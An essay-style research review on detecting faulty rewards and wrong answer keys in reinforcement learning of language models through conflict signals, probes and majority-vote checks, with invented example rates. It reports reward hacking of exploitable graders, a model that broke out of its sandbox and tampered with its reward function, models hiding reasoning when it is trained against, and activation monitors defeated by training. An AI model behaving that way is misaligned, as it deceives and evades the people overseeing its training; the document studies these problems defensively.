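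The axis could help an engineer find wrong answer keys if it followed correctness, but if it followed the reward, it would make the learned error look like a success. Either way, a single axis is a poor measure of conflict, because two strong and opposite influences could cancel out and leave a value near the middle, as we would also expect if neither were present.

### Correct, or only accepted?

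Reading knowledge and reward separately would help detect a clash between them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for separate signs that a model can judge whether a program is correct and predict whether the grader will accept it. They trained several models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on programming problems with a grader that a program could fool in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. By the end of training, the pass rate was 86% with this grader and 12% with a complete set of tests.

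At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how any exploit worked. They recorded the activations just before the model answered. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5 on how well it showed each of three abilities: assessing correctness, predicting the grader's decision and explaining the exploit. For each ability, the researchers subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones to get a direction. On new examples, these directions identified high-scoring answers with AUCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for the grader's decision and 0.85 for the exploit.

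The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 22, 43 and 96 of training, while sustained hacking began only around step 164. Removing all three directions from the model's activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while its coding accuracy on a separate test fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures also increased, so honest solutions rose by less than hacking fell.

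This comes closer than the other studies to measuring the two sides of a conflict, but it still falls short in two ways. First, the directions track how clearly the model assesses correctness and the grader's behaviour, not what it concludes about them. A program that the model confidently recognises as wrong but acceptable to the grader would score highly on both. Second, Beigi and colleagues read the activations while the model was judging someone else's finished program, whereas response conflict would have to occur while the model was writing its own, with the honest solution and the exploit both active.

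The model's reasoning about the fixed hacks changed in a way that might reflect such a conflict. At step 40 it defended 82% of them as correct. By step 200 it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Expressions of uncertainty were most common between those steps, as one would expect if conflict peaked partway through learning, or if the model were gradually discovering how the trick worked. By the time it was hacking most often, it could usually recognise the mismatch between the task and the grader, and showed little doubt about it.

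Beigi and colleagues also switched some models to a correct reward at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% of attempts to 3%. But when they asked about the fixed hacks, the models still showed all three abilities on about 73% of them, almost the same share as before the switch. When they restored the faulty grader after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. A model's knowledge of how to exploit a grader can therefore remain after the fault is corrected, so finding that knowledge does not show that the current reward is wrong.

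## How well could a conflict signal tell a faulty reward from a hard task?

When a conflict signal appears on a training problem, an engineer has to decide whether to check the answer key. The decision depends on what fraction of keys are wrong, how often the signal appears when the key is wrong, and how often it appears when the key is right. Nobody appears to have published the last two rates for a signal used to detect wrong answer keys.

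### Other causes of the same signs

Difficulty is the most common rival explanation for a conflict signal, because training sets contain many problems that the model fails. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt about 25,000 maths problems eight times each. Under one of the grading programs, 26% of attempts passed, and for 65% of the problems all eight attempts got the same grade. The model can have passed all eight attempts on at most 26% of the problems, so it failed all eight on at least 38%. A problem with a wrong answer key would produce the same grades if the model never matched the key.

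Ignoring flags on hard problems would mean missing real faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites tests of a language model that judged answers without a key. The model rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

A memorised answer can conflict with a model's reasoning even when the reward is correct. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview had memorised solutions to public programming problems. On one problem, the model wrote and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution and reproduced that solution's exact helper functions. Nothing suggests that the tests for this problem were faulty. Answer thrashing over variable names may have a similar cause.

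Ambiguous questions also make a model waver between answers, as with the probability problem whose answer could be 1/3 or 2/5. A flag on such a question is a false alarm if the engineer is looking only for wrong answer keys, but not if they also want to find questions that need rewriting.

Sometimes the key is right and the model wrongly disputes it. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Jev and an automatic grader both judged whether chatbot responses had complied with harmful requests. They disagreed 116 times, and human annotators sided with Jev in 49% of those cases. Jev's confident disagreements exposed defective labels in three collections of test questions, but in four others the labels depended on information Jev had not seen. The same could happen in training if a grader uses a requirement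 the prompt leaves out.

Signals taken from activations also respond to what a text is about. When Anthropic tested which tasks its models preferred, it measured how active their emotion vectors were just before they began to answer. In Opus 4.6, the "enraged" vector tended to be more active on tasks the model preferred (a correlation of 0.44), probably because many of them involved challenging problems or people in difficult circumstances. The model had not yet written any answer, let alone two competing ones, so the vector was responding to the task itself.

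### Faults that would produce no sign

A conflict signal can't reveal an error that the model shares with the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected. About half of those accepted programs really were wrong. A model that writes such a faulty program has probably not noticed the bug, so its assessment agrees with the reward.

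Many graders also reject right answers without rewarding any particular wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Most of these were rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. A grader like this might teach a model to write 0.5 instead of 1/2, which doesn't contradict anything the model knows. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful learning signal in that subject.

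A wrong key also causes no conflict if the model never gives the answer it lists. Yang and colleagues call such keys inactive, and an engineer who relied on conflict signals would miss all of them. Inactive keys still do harm because they waste the problems they belong to. A small Qwen model's average maths score after training was 44.5% with 10% inactive keys and 36.1% with 50%.

At the other extreme, the model may have learned the wrong answer so thoroughly that no other answer competes with it, much as practice makes a response automatic in people. The period in between, when answers do compete, can be short. With the grader that accepted approximate answers, it lasted only about 50 steps, so sampling transcripts every 100 steps could have missed it. A wrong answer key for a single problem should take longer to learn, because training returns to that problem only occasionally.

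### From flags to faulty tasks

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of rollouts come from tasks with wrong keys, and a conflict signal appears on 20% of those rollouts and 0.3% of the rest. Among 100,000 rollouts, 1,000 come from wrongly keyed tasks, and the signal flags 200 of them. It also flags 297 of the other 99,000. About 40% of the flags are therefore right. In general,

share of flags that are right = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

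where b is the share of rollouts from wrongly keyed tasks, s is how often the signal appears on those, and f is how often it appears on the others. The result is very sensitive to b. If only 0.1% of rollouts came from wrongly keyed tasks, about 6% of flags would be right, but if 10% did, 88% would be. Real collections vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference answers for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on steps in maths solutions.

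An engineer can also require more than one flag among a task's rollouts. If each rollout has a probability p of a flag, independently of the others, the probability of at least two flags among 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − 16p(1 − p)¹⁵

The chance that the engineer flags a task is about 86% when p is 20% and about 0.1% when p is 0.3%. If 100 out of 10,000 tasks had wrong answer keys, the engineer would flag about 86 of them and about 10 sound tasks, so about 89% of the flagged tasks would be faulty.

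The assumption of independence makes this too optimistic. If a hard task makes a model waver once, it will probably do so again. Xin measured a dependence of this kind for a different event, a grading program's mistakes. Within groups of eight rollouts, the mistakes had a correlation of 0.53. The standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

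For eight rollouts this gives 1.70. With the same correlation, 16 rollouts would give only 1.79, and no number of rollouts would give more than 1.89. Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but difficulty is what a conflict signal would have to distinguish from a faulty reward. Nobody has measured the correlation between conflict signals in this way, so it could be higher or lower than the correlation between grading mistakes.

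The table shows the results of applying the two-flag rule to 10,000 tasks under three assumptions. Every row uses the same average rates, and only their spread across tasks differs.

| Assumption | Wrongly keyed tasks flagged, out of 100 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 9,900 | Flagged tasks that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts are independent | 86 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% of sound tasks produce the signal on 20% of rollouts, and the others on 0.1% | 86 | 86 | 50% |
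| Each task has its own rate, varying enough to give a correlation of 0.53 | 39 | 68 | 37% |

More rollouts would not help with the second row, because a sound task that produces the signal 20% of the time looks the same as a faulty one however often the model attempts it. In the third row, requiring two flags gives a slightly worse result than the 40% for single flags. (The calculation for that row assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities that vary.)

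The invented 20% is also high compared with the rate of answer thrashing, which occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Even if every episode had come from tasks with wrong answer keys, and those tasks had supplied 1% of the transcripts, thrashing would have appeared in only 1% of the transcripts from those tasks. With independent rollouts, the two-flag rule would then find about one in 100 faulty tasks, so a useful signal would have to be much more common than visible thrashing.

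### Published error rates

There seem to be no published figures for a conflict signal's precision (the share of flags that are right), recall (the share of faults it flags) or false-positive rate in detecting wrong answer keys. Gupta and Joshi compare ten families of remedies for grading errors, and none relies on conflict between answers. Anthropic's accounts of its monitoring include examples but not these rates.

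Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their method uses agreement between rollouts as its signal. It replaces a problem's answer key with the model's most common answer when that answer has stayed the same and is becoming more frequent. With half the keys wrong, the most common answer was right on more than 90% of the problems the method selected. That figure includes problems whose keys were already correct, so it doesn't measure how often a key flagged as wrong would actually be wrong.

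It also wouldn't carry over to a cleaner training set. Suppose the method selects 40% of problems, roughly as it did in that experiment, and its answer is wrong on 5% of the selected problems with correct keys. If only 1% of 10,000 keys were wrong, it would challenge about 40 wrong keys and 198 correct ones, so about 17% of its challenges would be right.

A monitor's precision can be misleading without the base rate. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests a monitor that reads prompts an optimiser has rewritten to earn a faulty reward. In one setting, which used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the monitor's precision was 85%, even though it flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that caused little or no hacking. Precision was high because most of the prompts did cause hacking. If only 1% had, fewer than 2% of the flags would have been correct. In the other two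 settings, the false-positive rate was 4 to 5% and precision was 78% and 87%.

Comparing several attempts can improve detection, even though the attempts are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. In that test, comparing ten attempts raised a language model's average F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, but the score stayed between 0 and 0.4 on cheating that depended on the meaning of the code.

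Error rates can also change during training, so those measured beforehand may no longer hold. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tests monitors of a model's activations on a fixed set of responses. When training had used a monitor's score to adjust the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the hacking responses and raised few false alarms. When training had instead penalised the score directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the monitor flagged no responses. This happened with all four monitors, in all three runs of each.

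Thresholds may not carry over between kinds of task either. Jev's probabilities ranked alignment failures well, but on a typical test collection its average probability differed from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. Setting the threshold with ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but slightly worsened results on the collections with the most trustworthy labels. An engineer would probably need some checked answer keys from each kind of task before trusting a threshold there.

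### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers could measure the missing rates by planting wrong answer keys in a training set. Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below.

The researchers would take maths problems with verified answers and have the model attempt each one 64 times before training. From the problems it solved at least 90% of the time, they would choose some at random and replace the answer key with a wrong answer that the model had given once or twice. Choosing at random would make these problems comparable with the ones that keep their correct keys. They would do the same with problems the model never solved. They would need to verify that every planted answer was wrong, as Zhu and Kang did.

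A wrong answer key makes an easy problem look hard, so researchers should compare problems with wrong keys to similar problems with correct keys, and also to hard problems with the same pass rate.

Another group would reverse the geometry problem. The researchers would choose problems that the model's reasoning usually gets wrong, have the model memorise the right answers, and then reward those answers. The model's memory and reasoning would conflict, even though the answer keys were correct.

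| Problems | Key | Expected signal if it marks a faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably solved | Wrong | High partway through training |
| Reliably solved | Correct | Low |
| Never solved | Wrong | No higher than on hard problems with correct keys |
| Hard, with the same pass rate as the wrongly keyed problems | Correct | Low |
| Usually solved wrongly, with the right answer memorised | Correct | Low |

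The researchers should plant errors in only 1 or 2% of the training set, so that the measured precision would apply to a realistic one. With 200 wrongly keyed problems that the model could solve, they could estimate a detection rate near 86% to within about 5 percentage points. They should also include some wrong keys that the model's answers never match, which should produce no conflict.

At checkpoints every 10 or 20 steps, the model would attempt each problem 16 times. The researchers would count reversals and complaints in its reasoning, record the probabilities of the right and rewarded answers just before it states one, and test how early it can give the rewarded answer. They would also measure the emotion vectors and other features in its activations. They should repeat the measurements on a fixed set of texts, as Beigi and colleagues did, because the model's own writing changes during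 training, which alone could change the results. Rewording the problems would show whether the model could still find the right answers.

The researchers should compare every conflict signal with a simple baseline that checks whether the model's most common answer before training matches the answer key. On problems the model reliably solves, this check would find nearly all the wrong keys without any measure of conflict. To improve on this baseline, a conflict signal would have to find faults that it misses or give fewer false alarms. The researchers should choose thresholds in one run and test them on different problems in another.

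The hypothesis would gain strong support if, on solvable problems with wrong answer keys, a signal rose as the rewarded answer became common and then fell as the model learned that answer. The signal should also stay clearly lower in all the other groups, and most of the tasks it flags at the chosen threshold should have wrong keys.

The result would count against the hypothesis if no signal was ever higher on wrongly keyed problems the model had previously solved than on correctly keyed problems with the same pass rate, even though rewording the problems showed that the model still had the right answers. If the right answers disappeared as soon as training began to reward the wrong ones, there would be nothing left to conflict with the reward. A signal that was just as high for memorised correct answers might reflect real competition between responses, but an engineer could not use it to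 find the wrong keys. If the signal was just as high for wrong keys on problems the model had never solved, it would more likely reflect learning a new answer than knowing that the answer was wrong.

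## How can conflict signals be used to find and repair faulty rewards?

Signs of negative affect sometimes led Anthropic to badly framed training tasks, but most of the repairs it describes in detail began with other evidence, such as odd behaviour in transcripts or an automated review of the tasks. Adding a conflict signal to these checks would be worthwhile only if it found faults that easier checks miss.

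### How Anthropic repairs its training tasks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a repair from February 2026. Partway through reinforcement learning, Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also piling up disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again. Nothing in this account suggests an internal conflict. The model had carried over the habit of writing to a reviewer from tasks that did have one.

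By spring, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but people had to judge each flag. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. If faults are that common, even a mediocre detector could be useful, although wrong answer keys may account for few of the faults.

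Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. A better signal would not have helped, since the automated monitor had already found the faults.

To study the effects of leaving such faults unrepaired, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations. The experiment combined many faults in one model's training, so it provides little evidence about the harm from a single wrong answer key.

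Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a dataset that was supposed to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour but, because of a bug, also taught it to behave badly. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the dataset to train the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dataset contained examples to imitate rather than rewards, but developers who find a faulty reward face the same choice between correcting the model and starting again.

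### A repair procedure

No developer appears to have published a repair procedure built on conflict signals. One could have five steps:

1. Collect signals by task. The model attempts each task 16 times before training, and a program stores the answers. During training, the program records reversals, complaints, early answers and internal signals under the task that produced them.
2. Rank the tasks by how strong their signals are for their pass rate, because difficulty alone produces some signal.
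3. Recheck the answer key or grader without relying on the stored answer or the model's.
4. Repair the task, or remove it if nobody can settle what the right answer is.
5. Test what the model has already learned from the fault.

In the geometry problem, suppose that 15 of the 16 stored attempts end in 24 and one in 48, while the answer key lists 48. Later rollouts might also show answer thrashing, and the problem would rank near the top. Whoever rechecks it should solve it before seeing either number, because someone who has seen the key may look for a reading of the question that makes 48 right.

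For a programming task, the equivalent check is to write a solution that follows the instructions and see whether it passes the tests. Similarly, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of its models to confirm that a cybersecurity challenge has a solution before they run the test, because a model that can't complete a task as intended will often look for other ways to complete it.

The engineer then changes the key to 24 and looks for other keys from the same source. If the person who wrote this one forgot to halve the product of base and height, their keys for other triangle problems may have the same error, including some that produced no signal. If a question has two defensible answers, the engineer rewords it instead of changing the key.

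Correcting the answer key doesn't undo what the model has learned. Suppose the model now answers 48 in 99% of its attempts and gives the correct answer, 24, in the rest. Only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a 24 to reinforce, so unlearning can start as slowly as learning from the wrong key did. Once a 24 appears, its large advantage could make recovery quick. Correctly keyed problems of the same kind and a KL penalty would also help.

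To decide whether that is enough, the engineer can test the familiar wording, new wordings and other triangles. If the model still answers 48 only in the familiar wording, the damage is small and further training on the corrected problem will probably be enough. If the error has spread to other triangles, there is a better reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did when notes to the reviewer turned up on unrelated tasks. Even a model that behaves well after a repair may relapse easily, as the models in Beigi and colleagues' experiment did when the faulty grader returned.

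### Comparing the model's answers with the key

The engineer could have found this fault without measuring conflict, because 15 of the 16 answers contradict the answer key. This check adds little work for a developer who already samples attempts at a task to estimate its difficulty, since they only have to count the answers as well.

The share of disagreements caused by wrong answer keys depends on how often the keys are wrong and how often the model is wrong when it is nearly unanimous. If both error rates are 1%, about half of the disagreements come from wrong keys. If the model's rate is 5% and the keys' rate is still 1%, only about one in six does. In both cases, an engineer would have to recheck only a small part of the training set.

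The attempts must be sampled before the model is trained on the problem. Once the model answers 48 most of the time, its majority answer matches the key and the check no longer flags the problem.

### When the majority is wrong

If most of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, the same check flags a correct answer key. It also passes a wrong key that contains the same mistake.

Developers can make a model worse by training it on its own majority answers. Test-time reinforcement learning has no answer keys, so the training program treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct and rewards the rollouts that match it. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three small models trained this way. The models got worse on 21.6% of the problems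 and genuinely learned to solve only 0.7%.

The damage did not show in average accuracy. One Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 set, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to greater consistency on problems the models could already solve.

They also found an early warning that needs no answer key, which they call the flip rate:

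flip rate = recent training steps at which the most common answer changed ÷ recent training steps

In the same Llama model, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. By then, a wrong answer usually dominated the samples. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate and related measures to reduce or skip updates on problems at risk. For this model, that cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

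The flip rate is a kind of conflict signal, but it measures competition between attempts rather than within one. Its rise and fall match the expectation that conflict peaks partway through learning. In the geometry problem, it would be high while 24 and 48 were about equally common. But it would also be high when a correct answer key was teaching the model to replace an old mistake. Such learning hardly ever happened in the majority-vote experiments, but it is the purpose of ordinary training, where the flip rate would probably raise far more false alarms.

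*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 rollouts, in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and 4 give other answers. Majority voting rewards the 18 that share the wrong answer. By the formula for right-or-wrong grading, each of those 18 gets an advantage of about +0.88, and each right answer gets about −1.13. The next group is then likely to contain even fewer right answers.

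To fix this, they train a second model, the rectifier, on a limited set of problems with known answers. The training emphasises majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right. The rectifier takes a solution that gives the most common answer and scores it from 0 to 9. It accepts the answer if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it accepts neither, no rollout gets a reward.

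Shen and colleagues applied both methods to the same 92,160 responses from one training run. The rectifier reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It rewarded 73.1% fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. In all nine combinations of models and problems they tried, training with the rectifier also produced a more accurate model than training with majority voting.

In one comparison, the rectifier accepted 52% of wrong answers before its special training and 18% afterwards. An engineer who wants a language model to recheck answer keys should therefore first test it on problems where the popular answer is wrong, because it may simply confirm the majority.

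### Scoring conflict between a model and its reward

Open-ended responses rarely match word for word, so an engineer can't find a majority by counting them. Developers often grade such responses with a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences and gives each response a number. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose a way to measure how strongly a reward model disagrees with the language model it is about to train. They call it the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score, or PACS:

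PACS = |(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards − (log-probability − average log-probability) ÷ standard deviation of log-probabilities|

The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigned to the response before this training. The averages and standard deviations come from a sample of responses to the same prompt and put the two quantities on a common scale. PACS is high when an unlikely response gets a high reward or a likely one gets a low reward. To measure disagreement over a whole prompt, Liu and colleagues use the Kendall tau distance, which is based on how many pairs of responses the two models rank in opposite orders.

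The score for the 16 attempts at the geometry problem is easy to calculate if we use the probabilities of final answers instead of whole responses. With the wrong answer key, the reward term for 48 is +3.87, which is also its GRPO advantage. The probability term is −3.87, so PACS is about 7.75. With a correct key, both terms would be −3.87 and PACS would be zero.

PACS for the right answer is also 7.75 when the answer key is correct but the problem is so hard that the model gets it right only once in 16 attempts and gives the same wrong answer the other 15 times. The score measures how unexpected a reward is, and a reward can be unexpected either because it is wrong or because the model has something to learn.

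Liu and colleagues make the same distinction and say the two cases can be hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, a reward model that had not been trained on environmental harm gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. In another, the reward model rightly penalised advice on trafficking that the language model had been comparatively likely to give. They therefore send all high-conflict responses to people, use the feedback to improve the reward model, and then continue training. They report that this improved performance on two alignment tasks, even when the reward model was initially biased.

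This result supports using disagreement to decide what people should review. It doesn't establish what share of high-scoring responses had a faulty reward, which an engineer would need to know before changing any reward automatically. Length could also distort the ranking, because longer responses generally have a lower total log-probability.

### Asking a model whether the reward is wrong

If an engineer asks a language model whether a grader is faulty, the rewards may not contain enough information to answer. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options pays a point and a source reports each result. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the payouts have swapped, or the source has started to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so playing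 more rounds can't show which is correct.

Nik Khah then gave the models one verified record, stating the true result of a single round beside the reported one. In this game, a source that starts to lie keeps lying, so one record is enough. Similarly, in the geometry problem, one independently verified calculation shows that the key is wrong, while further rewards for 48 would leave the key unexplained, however many there were.

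Three models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning. The table shows how often they said the source was lying.

| Model | Source lying | Source honest, payouts unchanged | Source honest, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | almost 100% | 26% | 48% |

The models almost always caught a lying source but often accused an honest one. Some of the errors in the last column may come from trouble with the prompt, because Llama was right only 74% of the time in that situation even when the prompt stated the answer. The 38% figure is more reliable, because the larger Qwen model was always right with unchanged payouts when the prompt stated the answer. Irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered, also affected the results.

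At that rate, a model would be nearly useless for screening graders. If 1% of graders were faulty and the model flagged all of them along with 38% of the sound ones, fewer than 3% of the flagged graders would be faulty. These were older models with no chance to reason, and current ones would probably do better. But a developer should still measure how often a model flags sound graders, since the larger Qwen model would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of faulty ones.

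### What an internal signal could add

Internal signals are most useful when nobody can compare answers across attempts. A long programming task may take too much compute to attempt 16 times, and each attempt would produce different files. In the case of the missing deletion tool, a check on whether the work succeeded might have found nothing wrong, but the guilt feature flagged the episode from a single attempt.

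An internal signal might also help find a correct answer that most attempts missed. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a solution was correct, and it reached an AUC of 0.98. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score from each set of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

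An engineer could compare such a probe's scores with the answer key. If the probe gives 48 a low score but the grader gives it full reward, the key is worth rechecking, even if 48 is the most common answer. But the engineer would have to train the probe on problems with verified answers, and a probe trained on Countdown might not work for geometry.

The same experiment offers limited evidence about conflict within an attempt. In 490 rollouts, the model first gave a correct equation and then changed to a wrong one. The probe's average score was 0.86 as the model began the first answer and 0.15 as it began the last. In rollouts where both answers were wrong, the last one scored 0.09. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that no hidden signal of the earlier right answer remained. This is encouraging for finding wrong keys, because the activations indicated a probable error just before the model wrote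 it. But the result isn't evidence that the two answers were competing, and because the grader was correct, the model had not learned its wrong answers from a faulty reward.

### Why the signal should not become a reward

When Yeung and Ramaswamy used their accurate probe as the reward, the model's real accuracy fell by 25 percentage points in one experiment and 22 points in another. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that the probe associated with correct answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

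Penalising a conflict signal would risk the same failure. A model that thrashes between the answers 24 and 48 could avoid the penalty by answering 24, or by answering 48 without showing any conflict. As long as the answer key wrongly lists 48, the second option earns more reward.

Yeung and Ramaswamy found a safer design, which multiplies the grader's reward by the probe's score. A wrong answer then earns little, even if its probe score is high. But this protection relies on a correct grader. If the answer key wrongly lists 48 instead of 24, an answer of 24 earns nothing whatever its probe score, and a low probe score for 48 only makes its reward smaller. If just one rollout in a group ended in 48, GRPO would cancel even that reduction, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to that one reward.

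Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning, out of concern that a model would learn to hide its real reasoning. It also built a classifier to catch models probing or escaping their training environments, and modified it so that training would not encourage models to evade detection.

The company has not always kept to this. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimates that written reasoning accidentally influenced the reward in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Anthropic has since added technical safeguards.

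Such accidents make it harder to interpret a transcript that shows little sign of conflict. Answer thrashing was rarer in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, and far more of Mythos Preview's training had exposed its reasoning to the reward. Anthropic has published nothing that links the two, but the exposure makes it harder to rule out that the model had learned to express less conflict.

An engineer can also create this pressure by accident when acting on a signal. If the engineer discarded only the geometry rollouts with complaints, those that end in 48 without a complaint would still be rewarded, which comes close to penalising complaints. Correcting the answer key changes the reward for every rollout of the problem, whether or not the model complained. It is therefore safer to repair or remove whole tasks. Some pressure would remain if a developer kept choosing training methods that produced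 fewer flags, so it would make sense to reserve at least one signal for checking the finished model.
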